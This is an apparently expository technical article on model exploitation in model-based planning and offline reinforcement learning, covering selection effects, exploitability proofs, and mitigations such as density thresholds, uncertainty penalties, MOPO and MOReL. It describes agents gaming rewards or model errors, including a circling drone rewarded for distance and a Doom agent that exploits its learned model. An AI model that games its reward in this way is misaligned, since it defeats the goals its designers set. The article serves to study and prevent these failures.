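# Myopic failure in model-based planning: how short-sighted optimisation leads an agent where its learned model is unreliable

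## Planning with a model learned from data

In model-based planning, a computer predicts the results of various courses of action and takes the one with the best predicted result. For many machines nobody can write down the physics exactly, so engineers fit a model to recordings of the machine in operation. The model's predictions are reliable only in situations similar to those recorded. A planner that looks only a short way ahead can choose steps that all pass its checks and still bring the machine to a point from which all further motion leads away from the recorded data. Researchers call this behaviour myopic.

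Katie Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, illustrates myopic failure with a drone that has to fly as straight as possible without hitting anything, with a tree some way ahead. The drone's controller rejects only actions that would cause a collision at the next time step, so the drone flies straight until the tree is one step away. The controller then rejects flying straight, but no turn is sharp enough to miss the tree. The crash became certain several steps earlier, at a position that was safe in itself but led to failure whatever the drone did afterwards. Kang calls such a position "irrecoverable". A controller that took the whole flight into account would have turned early.

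Kang then applies the same example to data, replacing the tree with a region absent from the recordings. A fitted model predicts correctly where it had examples to fit, but may be badly wrong elsewhere. A controller that relies on the model can then choose an action because of a prediction error, a problem known as model exploitation. Unlike a tree, an unfamiliar region does no damage by itself, and the drone may cross it unharmed. But the controller loses its basis for planning there, because it is comparing actions using predictions that no recording supports. As with the tree, the last chance to avoid the region can come well before the drone reaches its edge.

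### States, transitions and the fitted model

A state *s* is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and an action *a* is what the agent (the standard word for whatever selects the actions) does next. Rochkoulets, De Jonghe and Ishteva (2026), in *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples*, use as one of their test cases a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Its state has six numbers, for position, tilt and their rates of change, and its action has two, for the thrust on each side. A reward r(s, a) is a number that scores how well a state and an action serve the task. The true dynamics f give the next state:

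s′ = f(s, a)

One recorded triple (s, a, s′) is a transition, and a collection of N transitions is the dataset. The learned model f̂ is a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes *s* and *a* and returns a predicted next state. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, the technical paper behind Kang's article, fit it in the ordinary way. They adjust the network's parameters to make the average squared prediction error on the dataset as small as possible:

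minimise (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) − s′ᵢ‖²

*Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly the same formula. Its network predicts the change from *s* to *s′* rather than *s′* itself, because over a very short time step the two states are almost alike and the action seems to make little difference.

The sum covers only the recorded transitions, so two functions that agree on all N of them have the same loss, even if they differ wildly in a forest that the drone never entered. Which function the fitting produces depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the details of the optimiser. Testing on held-out recordings from the same flights cannot show which function is more accurate in the forest, because those recordings do not cover it either.

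A learned model can still predict well away from its data. One of the tasks in Rochkoulets and colleagues' experiments has linear dynamics, which their method recovered exactly from a small sample. A linear function that is right at enough points is right everywhere, but this helps only if the system really is linear, and a low error on the data does not prove that it is. Nagabandi and colleagues trained networks on recordings of simulated robots taking random actions. The resulting controllers could follow curved paths and make U-turns, well beyond anything the robots had done in training. Yet when the task was to run forward as fast as possible, retraining mostly on transitions that the controller itself had produced improved performance significantly. The models were evidently useful some way beyond their data, but the experimenters had to run the robots to find out how far, because the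 fitting error does not measure this.

### One cycle of model-predictive control

The model f̂ is trained to predict the next state, but at run time it is used to help find a sequence of actions, as Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. The common procedure for this is model-predictive control (MPC). Rochkoulets and colleagues use its simplest form, random shooting. On their quadrotor, where a time step lasts 0.02 seconds, the controller goes through the following cycle.

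1. It takes the current state and draws K = 1,000 random sequences of H = 40 actions each.
2. It simulates every sequence with the learned model. The first action and the current state go into f̂, the predicted state goes back in with the second action, and so on for 40 steps.
3. It scores each sequence by adding up the rewards along the simulated path.
4. It executes the first action of the best sequence and throws the other 39 away.
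5. It reads the state in which the quadrotor has actually arrived, and starts again.

In symbols, the controller looks for the actions a₀, a₁, … that maximise

Σ r(ŝₖ, aₖ) for k = 0, …, H − 1, where ŝ₀ is the current state and ŝₖ₊₁ = f̂(ŝₖ, aₖ).

H is the planning horizon. With 40 steps of 0.02 seconds, the agent plans 0.8 seconds ahead and calls the model 40,000 times for every action it executes. Other versions of MPC search more efficiently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018), for example, uses a method that draws new sequences close to earlier ones that scored well. Horizons still remain short. Nagabandi and colleagues planned 0.1 seconds ahead, in 10 steps of 0.01 seconds, for a path-following task with the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Kang and colleagues give 10 or 20 steps as typical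 in current practice, about 150 times shorter than the full task.

Replanning at every step protects against small errors. After 0.02 seconds the controller replaces its simulated state with the measured one, so prediction errors do not accumulate over the flight as they would if it carried out all 40 actions without new measurements. But by the time a new measurement shows that the tree is close, the drone no longer has enough distance to turn. Each new plan also uses the same f̂, so an error that biases the plan towards flying straight will do so again in the next cycle.

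The score in the formula includes only predicted reward, not the number of recordings behind each prediction. A path through unrecorded states therefore scores the same as a path through well-recorded ones if their predicted rewards are equal. Designers can add a term for this, either a density threshold, which forbids unfamiliar steps, or an uncertainty penalty, which lowers the score for taking them.

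MPC is one of two common uses for a learned model. The other is to train a policy, a function that maps a state directly to an action, on trajectories simulated with f̂, as the Dreamer family of agents does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two by when the computation happens, which is at decision time for MPC and during training for Dreamer. The Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, adds that planning at decision time can adapt at once when the goal changes, but is exposed to the model's errors again at each step. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns that policies trained in simulation also depend on the model's accuracy, especially on trajectories outside the training distribution. The practical difference is that with MPC, a designer can inspect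 the candidate plan before the agent moves and constrain it as a safeguard, without retraining anything. Kang and colleagues chose MPC for their experiments partly because it makes such a constraint simple to evaluate.

### Data density

To say that a state is "near the data" calls for a measure. Data density, P(s, a), is how likely a state-action pair is under the distribution that produced the training data. When states and actions are few, one can count. Suppose that a drone's log holds 1,000 transitions, sorted into three places and three actions:

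| Place | Turn left | Fly straight | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 150 | 400 | 150 |
| Forest edge | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| Among the trees | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Dividing each count by 1,000 gives an estimate of the density. Flying straight has density 0.40 over the open field, 0.04 at the forest edge, and zero among the trees. A pair is in-distribution if its density is at least c, a level the designer chooses. With c = 0.03, all six pairs in the first two rows are in-distribution and the three in the last row are not. With c = 0.10, flying straight at the forest edge is no longer in-distribution, but the two turns there still are. Density depends on both the place and the action, so an action can be unfamiliar even in a familiar place.

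The sum of squared errors also weights each pair by its count. A pair with 400 recordings contributes 400 terms and a pair with 10 contributes 10, so the squared error at the rarer pair must be forty times as large to have the same weight in the fit.

Real states are continuous and no two recordings coincide, so engineers can't estimate P(s, a) by counting. Instead, they fit a second function, a density model, to the same dataset. The density model can also be wrong, and high density doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Kang and colleagues concede that being in-distribution does not ensure accuracy, and adopt the condition because it is simple and widely used. The Shanghai team likewise separates model bias, which is systematic error within the training distribution, from distribution shift, where the agent visits states unlike those in training and the model has to extrapolate. A limit on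 density addresses only distribution shift.

### Lack of data and randomness

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is randomness in the system itself, which Chua and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose gusts cross the open field, so that the drone ended up in a slightly different spot in each of the log's 400 recordings of flying straight there. Another 4,000 recordings would measure this scatter more precisely but would not shrink it. The second reason is a lack of data, which causes epistemic uncertainty. Predictions among the trees are uncertain in this way because nobody has flown straight there and recorded the result. Epistemic uncertainty vanishes, in principle, as the data grow without limit, but the new data have to come from the right place. More flights over the field would barely improve the model's predictions for the forest.

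Planners need to distinguish randomness in the environment from a lack of data because the two call for different responses. A planner can allow for gusts of known strength by leaving a margin, but it has no figure from which to calculate a margin for a region missing from the data. Many dynamics models output a variance along with the predicted state, but Chua and colleagues warn that this variance is arbitrary for out-of-distribution inputs, because the training loss constrains neither the variance nor the prediction there. To address this, they trained five networks on resampled versions of the dataset and treated disagreement among them as a sign that data are lacking.

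Kang and colleagues exclude the gusts by assuming that f is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. All remaining uncertainty comes from limited data.

### Two senses of "myopic"

A planner is myopic about reward when it ignores reward beyond its horizon. Nagabandi and colleagues call their own short-horizon controller myopic in this sense. Their hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded mainly for forward speed, learned within 10,000 steps of experience to make two or three hops, then stopped improving. The speed reward gave a controller with so short a horizon too little information to keep the robot upright for longer. They also found that very short horizons hurt performance in their running tasks, "perhaps due to greedy behavior and entry into unrecoverable states", but they did not test this explanation separately.

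A planner is myopic about data density, in Kang and colleagues' sense, when it checks that the steps in its plan are in-distribution but not whether the agent can stay in-distribution afterwards. The table above gives an example. Suppose c is 0.03 and flying straight from the forest edge takes the drone into the trees. A planner that checks only one step finds a density of 0.04 and allows the move. At the next step the best available density is 0.01, so every action is out-of-distribution.

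Either fault can occur without the other. A controller with a perfect estimate of all future reward under f̂ would not be myopic about reward, but it could still fly into the forest, because the estimate comes from the model whose predictions fail there. A drone that never leaves the part of the data where it can remain indefinitely may still use up its battery on a quick gain and have none left for the flight home.

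## How a planner comes to prefer actions its model misjudges

A learned model overrates some plans and underrates others. These errors would tend to cancel out if the planner picked plans at random, but it picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it, so the top-ranked plans tend to be overrated. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. The model's largest errors usually occur where data are scarce, so choosing the plan with the highest predicted reward draws the agent towards the regions where its model is least reliable.

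### A worked example

Suppose the drone's planner compares 1,025 plans, of which 1,000 stay over the open field, where recordings are plentiful, and 25 go through the forest, where there are hardly any. Every plan would actually earn a reward of 10. The model's prediction for each plan is 10 plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The standard deviation, or typical size, of the error is 0.1 for field plans and 1 for forest plans.

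On average, the largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 25 lies 1.97 above it. This gives the amount by which the model overrates the best-looking plan of each kind:

| | Over the field | Through the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 1,000 | 25 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average error of the best-looking plan | 3.24 × 0.1 ≈ 0.3 | 1.97 × 1 ≈ 2 |

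The planner therefore compares the best field plan, which seems to be worth about 10.3, with the best forest plan, which seems to be worth about 12. Forest plans make up only 2.4% of the candidates, but the planner chooses one of them in all but about one case in 100,000. Even if there were only one forest plan among the 1,000 field plans, it would score highest 37% of the time.

So far the planner has lost no reward, because all the plans are equally good. It predicts 12 for the forest plan it picks and gets 10, the same as any field plan would have earned. Now suppose every forest plan would really earn 9. The predictions for the forest also drop by 1, but the best of them is still about 11, and the planner picks a forest plan about 91% of the time. Each time it does, it earns 1 less than any of the 1,000 field plans would have earned.

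Searching more plans increases the error of the best-looking one, but slowly. With ten times as many plans of each kind, its average error rises from 0.3 to 0.4 over the field and from 2 to 2.8 in the forest.

The example assumes that the errors are independent, but a neural network's errors are not. Two plans that share most of their steps also share most of their errors. In the extreme case, all 25 forest plans have the same error and are equivalent to one plan. The planner then chooses the forest 37% of the time instead of nearly always, and the average error when it does is about 1 instead of 2. But a shared error persists when the planner replans.

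The other important assumption is that the errors have mean zero. To keep the planner away from unfamiliar plans, a model would have to underrate them strongly on average. In the original example, with all plans equally good, it would have to underrate the forest by 3, three times the typical error, to reduce the chance of choosing it to about 1%. The ordinary fitting procedure does not push a network to underrate unfamiliar plans. If the network overrates them on average, the planner will favour them even more than in the example.

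### Compounding error and reward hacking

Model exploitation is easy to confuse with compounding prediction error, but only exploitation requires an optimiser. Suppose an engineer fixes a sequence of 40 actions and uses the model to predict where the drone will end up. Each prediction starts from the one before, so the error may be large by the fortieth step, even though nobody has chosen between plans. Conversely, a planner can exploit a model using one-step plans, in which errors cannot compound. The two often occur together because compounding makes the scores of long plans less accurate, which gives the planner larger errors to exploit.

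In reward hacking, the model can predict the dynamics correctly, but the reward is wrong. Suppose a drone's owner wants it to deliver parcels but rewards it for metres flown. The model correctly predicts that flying in circles will earn the most reward, so training it on more flight recordings would not stop the circling. Comparing the predicted reward with the reward received distinguishes reward hacking from model error. The circling drone gets the reward its model predicted, but a drone that flies into a tree because its model predicted clear air does not.

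### Ranking policies in opposite order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, gives a formal definition. Let J_f(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average under the true dynamics, with later rewards counting for somewhat less, and let J_f̂(π) be the total under the learned model. For a given task and a given set of policies, the pair f and f̂ is exploitable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

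J_f(π) > J_f(π′) and J_f̂(π′) > J_f̂(π).

A learned model is exploitable when π is actually better but the model ranks π′ higher. The forest plans, which earned 9 but were predicted to earn 11, are an example. Exploitability depends on how the model orders policies, not on how accurate its predictions are. A model that overrated every policy by exactly 5 would be inaccurate but not exploitable, because the order would stay the same. A very accurate model could still reverse two policies of nearly equal value.

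The definition adapts Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking, replacing the two reward functions with two models of the dynamics. The 2026 paper proves that any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by constructing a suitable second reward function. The reverse does not hold. Suppose the reward depends only on the action, and each policy repeats a single action. A wrong reward function can still rank the policies incorrectly, but a wrong model of the dynamics cannot, because the states the agent reaches affect neither its actions nor its rewards.

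The paper's main result, Corollary 1, is that on any set of policies containing an open subset, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent models is exploitable. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every slight variation of that policy's action probabilities. A model is trivial if all policies earn the same return under it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies the same way, including ties.

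Under Corollary 1, a simplified model that misses some distinctions between policies must also put some worse policy ahead of a better one. This holds for any set of policies that contains an open subset, unless the model rates all policies the same, which makes it useless for planning. The corollary therefore rules out the harmless simplification a designer might hope for, where the model treats some unequal policies as tied but never reverses their order.

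The proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If, somewhere in the open subset, such a change raises the true reward and lowers the predicted one, then that change and its opposite give two policies that f and f̂ rank in opposite order. If no such change exists anywhere in the subset, the true and predicted rewards always rise and fall together there. Both rewards are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so this agreement extends to all other policies, and the two models are equivalent.

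The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and the paper leaves continuous problems, such as flying a drone, to future work. The corollary also does not apply to a finite list of policies, such as the 1,000 random action sequences an MPC planner might draw. The paper has no general result for finite sets. Its counterexample is a task with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so exploitation could not happen there.

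Corollary 1 shows only that a reversed pair exists somewhere in the set, not that the planner chooses a bad policy. Corollary 2 shows that such pairs exist even among policies close to the best, so the problem is not limited to policies that nobody would use. But if both policies are within a small amount ε of the best, picking the worse one is at most ε worse than picking the better one. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. It also gives a graded definition, which counts only reversals larger than a chosen ε under both models, and derives from it a horizon short enough to rule these out.

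The paper's small examples, with three states and a maximum possible reward of 10, suggest that the size of a model's errors is a poor guide to how much damage they do. In one pair of models, the transition probabilities differed by up to 0.81, and the largest reversal was 0.66. In another, they differed by up to 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35. These pairs came from a search through random models, so they don't show what usually happens.

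Corollary 1 does not take data density into account, so by its definition a model with tiny errors everywhere is just as exploitable as one that is accurate over the field and badly wrong in the forest. The selection effect is the reason to expect the worst trouble in the forest, and it depends on the errors being larger there.

### History of the idea

Engineers recognised the danger before it had this name. Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, pointed out that the simplest methods assume the learned model is correct and optimise against it. To prevent catastrophic failures during learning, his algorithm used the model's uncertainty estimates to limit exploration. He demonstrated it on a simulated four-dimensional control problem. Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen's PILCO (2011) also took uncertainty into account, using a statistical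 model called a Gaussian process. At the time, the problem was usually called "model bias".

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, described the selection effect in neural networks. They trained policies for simulated robots inside a learned model. When the model was a single network, the predicted reward for a swimming robot rose during optimisation while the real reward fell. They argue that standard precautions against overfitting, such as cross-validation, are not enough, because the optimiser moves towards places where data are scarce. Stopping when predicted reward no longer improves on a separate set of starting states only partly helps, because the same model makes the same mistakes there.

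To remedy this, they trained several networks on the same data and picked one at random to predict each simulated step. A policy that relies on one network's error then benefits from it only when that network is picked. Performance kept improving as the number of networks rose from one to 5, 10 and 20. Averaging the networks' predictions worked less well. With the half-cheetah, the policy learned to exploit the average too, and its real performance declined late in training.

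The most cited demonstration comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a task from the video game Doom, then tested it in the real game. In the task, monsters shoot fireballs at the agent, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were.

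| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber saw the agent move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which is a clear case of model exploitation. The score of 2,086 is weaker evidence of exploitation because, according to *World Models* (2018), the preprint of the same work, the simulated monsters at temperature 0.1 fail to shoot whatever the agent does. Almost any policy would get a near-perfect score there, so the agent didn't have to find an error to exploit, and it had no fireballs to practise on.

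The 2026 paper traces the term "model exploitation" to Ha and Schmidhuber and to Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019). *When to Trust Your Model*, the 2019 paper, reported that combining several networks with short simulated runs was enough to prevent model exploitation.

### Overestimated values in a current planner

Some recent planners look only a few steps ahead and add an estimate of the reward still to come after the last simulated step. This estimate, V̂, is called a value function. TD-MPC2, a leading method of this type, chooses the plan that maximises

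Σ γᵏ r(ŝₖ, aₖ) + γᴴ V̂(ŝ_H) for k = 0, …, H − 1,

where γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. If V̂ is too high for some final state, the planner will favour plans that end there, just as it favours plans for which f̂ is too optimistic.

*TD-M(PC)2* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared V̂ in four simulated tasks with the average return that the system's learned policy earned over 100 episodes. V̂ was 15% too high for a one-legged hopper with a four-dimensional action and 231% too high for a trotting dog with a 36-dimensional one. For a humanoid robot with 61 action dimensions, it was 746% too high in a sliding task and 2,159% too high in running.

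Value overestimation in TD-MPC2 has been traced to a mismatch between the planner and the policy trained alongside it. The value estimate V̂ predicts the return the policy would earn, but the planner collects the data and often acts differently. If V̂ is too high for an action that only the policy would take, the planner collects no data to correct it. Training also pushes the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated value, which favours overrated ones.

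To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues added a term to the policy's training that keeps the policy close to the actions the planner has taken. The overestimation shrank considerably in all four tasks. The average final score on a set of humanoid movement tasks was more than double that of TD-MPC2, but the gain on seven other tasks was slight. A version whose policy only copied the planner's actions did almost as well in the two tasks where they tried it, which suggests that most of the benefit came from staying near the data.

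These results support the general mechanism, but the errors were in the value function, not the learned dynamics. The evidence that planning amplifies these errors is also less direct than the measurements. It rests partly on an upper bound that Lin and colleagues call quite loose, and another of their results suggests the opposite. The planner simulates H steps before it uses V̂, so an error in V̂ is multiplied by γᴴ in the plan's score, which makes the planner less sensitive to the error than a policy that acts on V̂ directly.

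### Planning in unfamiliar mazes

A planner with no safeguard against selecting actions its model misjudges can still do well in new surroundings. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. The study compared six methods on 23 datasets from simple navigation tasks, in which a point has to reach a goal. One method planned with a latent dynamics model, which predicts a compressed description of the next image instead of the image itself. It scored plans only by predicted distance to the goal, with no term for density or uncertainty. The other five methods learned to act from the data without planning.

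In one experiment, Sobal and colleagues trained all six methods on random movements in a few mazes and tested them in mazes with different layouts. The planner did best, even with only five training mazes, and it was the only method whose performance held up as the new layouts became less like the old ones. This is probably because each step in a new maze, such as moving along a corridor or bumping into a wall, resembles steps in the training data, even though the maze as a whole is unfamiliar. Mistakes also did little harm, since hitting a wall only delayed the agent and it replanned every four steps. The researchers caution that their findings may not carry over to more complex settings such as physical robots.

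Another experiment tested the planner with and without recordings of a step that the task required. The agent had to get from one room to another through a door. When about 35% of the recordings passed through the door, the planner succeeded 79.6% of the time, the lowest rate of the six methods. When none did, it succeeded 34.4% of the time. Four of the other methods fell further, to between 8% and 26%, while HILP, which learns how many steps apart any two states are, stayed at 100%. The planner's drop shows how much it depended on recordings of the door, but not how it failed. The model may have overrated routes that led nowhere, which would be model exploitation, or it may have wrongly predicted that the agent could not get through the door, causing the planner to miss a good route.

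## Density thresholds and uncertainty penalties

Density thresholds and uncertainty penalties both counter a planner's preference for overrated plans. A threshold removes unfamiliar plans from the comparison, while a penalty lowers their scores.

With a density threshold, the planner maximises predicted reward as before, but only over plans that satisfy

P(ŝₖ, aₖ) ≥ c for every k = 0, …, H − 1.

One step below c rules out the whole plan, whatever its predicted reward. With an uncertainty penalty, every plan remains available and the planner maximises

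Σ [r̂(ŝₖ, aₖ) − λ u(ŝₖ, aₖ)] for k = 0, …, H − 1.

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error at that step, and λ, which the designer chooses, is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of u.

Suppose the planner compares two plans. One goes through a sparsely recorded region, with r̂ = 10 and u = 2, and the other stays in a densely recorded region, with r̂ = 5 and u = 0.1.

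| Rule | Sparse plan | Dense plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward only | 10 | 5 | Sparse |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 8 | 4.9 | Sparse |
| Penalty, λ = 3 | 4 | 4.7 | Dense |
| Threshold, with the sparse plan below c | Forbidden | 5 | Dense |

The penalty changes which plan the agent chooses once λ exceeds about 2.6. But at λ = 3 the agent would still choose the sparse plan if its predicted reward were above 10.7, and a prediction that high may itself be a model error. The density threshold would reject the sparse plan even if its predicted reward were 1,000.

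A threshold may leave the planner with no permitted action, as in the earlier example where a one-step check let the drone fly in among the trees. With a penalty instead, the planner would still choose the plan with the best penalised score.

The right λ also depends on how many plans the planner searches. In the earlier example with 1,000 field plans and 25 forest plans, the model overrated the best-looking forest plan by about 2 and the best-looking field plan by about 0.3. If u is the typical size of the error, which is 1 in the forest and 0.1 over the field, the two plans score the same on average when λ is about 1.8. With ten times as many plans of each kind, λ has to be about 2.7 for the scores to be equal. A penalty that was large enough for one planner may be too small for another that searches more plans with the same model.

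### Estimating density and uncertainty

The simplest density model is a kernel density estimate. It places a small bell curve on each recorded state-action pair xᵢ and averages their heights at the point of interest x:

P̂(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ K_h(x − xᵢ)

The engineer chooses h, the width of the curves. If h is too large, gaps in the data look covered, and if it is too small, the space between neighbouring recordings looks empty.

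A normalising flow is a neural network g that learns a reversible mapping from the data to a standard normal distribution, whose density has a known formula. The density of the original data then follows from

log P̂(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|,

where p_Z is the normal density. The second term corrects for stretching. In one dimension, if g stretches the neighbourhood of x to twice its length, the data there were packed twice as tightly as they are after the mapping, so the density at x is twice the normal density at g(x).

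Engineers usually set u to the disagreement within an ensemble of networks, as Chua and colleagues did. If four networks predict that the drone will move 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.4 metres, the largest disagreement is 0.4 metres. Training makes the networks agree where recordings are plentiful. Elsewhere, their different starting weights usually lead to different predictions, but the networks may also make the same mistake, and then u is small even though the error is large.

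*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) lists three common measures of u: the largest variance that any network predicts, the variance of the ensemble as a whole, and the square root of the ensemble variance. All three rise where data is scarce, but also where the environment is random, so they would penalise the drone for flying through well-recorded gusts. The paper cites a 2022 comparison in which no measure was best in every environment.

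### MOPO and its lower bound

In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) worked out when a penalty guarantees that a policy will earn at least its predicted score. They studied offline learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. MOPO uses the learned model to train a policy rather than to plan at decision time, but the penalty has the same form in both cases.

The derivation starts from the cost of one wrong prediction. Let V(s) be the total reward that a policy π would really earn from state s onwards. If the model predicts f̂(s, a) when the true next state is f(s, a), the simulation continues from the wrong place, which changes the total by the difference in V between the two states. Adding up these differences along the simulated path gives the exact gap between predicted and true return. For deterministic dynamics,

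J_f̂(π) − J_f(π) = Σ γᵗ⁺¹ [V(f̂(ŝₜ, aₜ)) − V(f(ŝₜ, aₜ))].

V is unknown, but suppose that moving one unit through the state space changes it by at most L. Each bracket is then at most L times the prediction error. If

u(s, a) ≥ ‖f̂(s, a) − f(s, a)‖ for every s and a, and λ = γL,

then the total penalty is at least as large as the gap, and the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return for every policy. Yu and colleagues also prove a version for random dynamics.

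MOPO's policy, the one with the highest penalised return, is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. If some policy would truly earn 100 and its total penalty is 5, MOPO's policy earns at least 90. The gap can be twice the penalty because the model may underestimate the better policy's return as well as overestimate the chosen policy's.

The condition is hard to meet because u has to bound the error everywhere, including where there are no recordings to check it against. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they tuned λ by hand instead of using the value from the theory. Chua and colleagues' warning that a network's predicted variance is arbitrary away from the data also applies here. Later methods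 of this kind typically use disagreement between the networks instead, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The practical version still helped when Yu and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, using the half-cheetah, the hopper and walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. MOPO beat MBPO, the method from *When to Trust Your Model* that it builds on, on 11 of 12 datasets. The largest gain was on a half-cheetah dataset, from 9.7 to 63.3. The exception was a hopper dataset on which MBPO scored 56.0 and MOPO 23.7, while copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. MBPO's combination of several networks and short simulated runs seemed sufficient when the agent could keep collecting data, but evidently was not without new data to correct the model.

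Yu and colleagues also designed two tasks that the agent could do well only by going beyond the recorded data. In the first, the half-cheetah had to jump, but the data came from training it to run. The best recorded episode would have earned 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO averaged 4,017 and MBPO 2,971. In the second, a four-legged robot trained to run straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded episode would have earned 2,312, while MOPO averaged 2,531 and MBPO 14. A strict density threshold might well have ruled out the behaviour that earned these scores.

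### MOReL and the halt state

At the same time, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) developed MOReL, a stricter method that divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's predicted probabilities for the next state are guaranteed to be within α of the true ones. When the simulated agent reaches an unknown pair, it moves to an extra state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at every step.

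If rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, halting gives a total return of −100, the worst possible. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to avoid unknown pairs. If it can't avoid them, it can still choose the plan that reaches one latest, because discounting reduces the penalty for a later halt. MOReL classifies pairs by a hard rule, as a density threshold does, but always leaves the agent a permitted action.

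Kidambi and colleagues prove a limit on how far a policy's return in this pessimistic simulation can exceed its true return. When the largest reward is 1, one term in this limit is 2γα/(1 − γ)², where α bounds the model's error in the known region. If γ is 0.99, that term is 19,800α and true returns lie between −100 and 100, so the limit is uninformative unless α is below about 0.01.

Pessimism also reduces reward if the best policy uses unknown pairs. With a perfect model of the known region, this loss is at most 200 × 0.99ᵀ, where T is the step at which the best policy first uses such a pair. The bound is 73 if T is 100 and 1.3 if T is 500. Kidambi and colleagues show that in the worst case every offline method has a loss nearly this large, so the loss is due to the missing data rather than MOReL's rule.

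Since computing α requires knowing the true dynamics, the practical version trains four networks and labels a state-action pair unknown when the largest disagreement between the networks exceeds a tuned threshold. Kidambi and colleagues compared this version with the same training method without the halt state. On the hopper, half-cheetah and walker tasks, the policy trained without the halt state improved at first, then got worse after a few hundred updates, which suggests that it was exploiting errors in the model. With the halt state, the policy improved nearly steadily, and its simulated return never substantially exceeded its real return.

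On the 12 D4RL datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6. MOPO scored higher on all four half-cheetah datasets, and MOReL on all eight hopper and walker datasets. Yu and colleagues had suggested that a soft penalty like MOPO's lets an agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. That would help the half-cheetah, whose episodes always run to full length, more than robots whose episodes end when they fall. But the two methods also differ in how they measure uncertainty and train their policies, so the scores don't isolate the effect of using a soft penalty instead of MOReL's hard threshold.

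### Later methods

Penalties of this kind are still common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives r − λu as the generic form, and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes step-by-step penalties from ensembles as typical but warns that poor uncertainty estimates often reduce performance. MOReL's halt state also remains in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated episodes when they leave a trusted region, but then gives zero reward rather than a negative one. Zero reward deters the agent from leaving only if it expects to earn more than zero by staying inside.

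Other recent methods build caution into the dynamics. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) treats the dynamics as a variable within a set of possibilities and looks for a policy that is robust across the set. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) trains a pessimistic model, which predicts next states with values close to the worst in a surrounding set. With these methods, the designer doesn't have to convert uncertainty into units of reward, but the size of the set determines how cautious the agent is. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replaces deliberate pessimism with a Bayesian approach.

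### Whether low density means high error

A density threshold protects against model error only if error is high where density is low, which isn't always the case. A robot's foot may strike the ground thousands of times in the data, yet the sudden change in force at contact is hard for a network to fit. By contrast, a drone's motion through still air may be so regular that a few recordings are enough to model it accurately.

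*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several ensemble measures with the model's true error, which researchers can calculate in a simulator. In simulated runs of the hopper, ensemble variance followed the true error most closely. The measures correlated more strongly with error than with distance from the training distribution. This supports ensemble-based penalties, but it also shows that distance from the data and model error are different quantities, so a planner that avoids one does not necessarily avoid the other.

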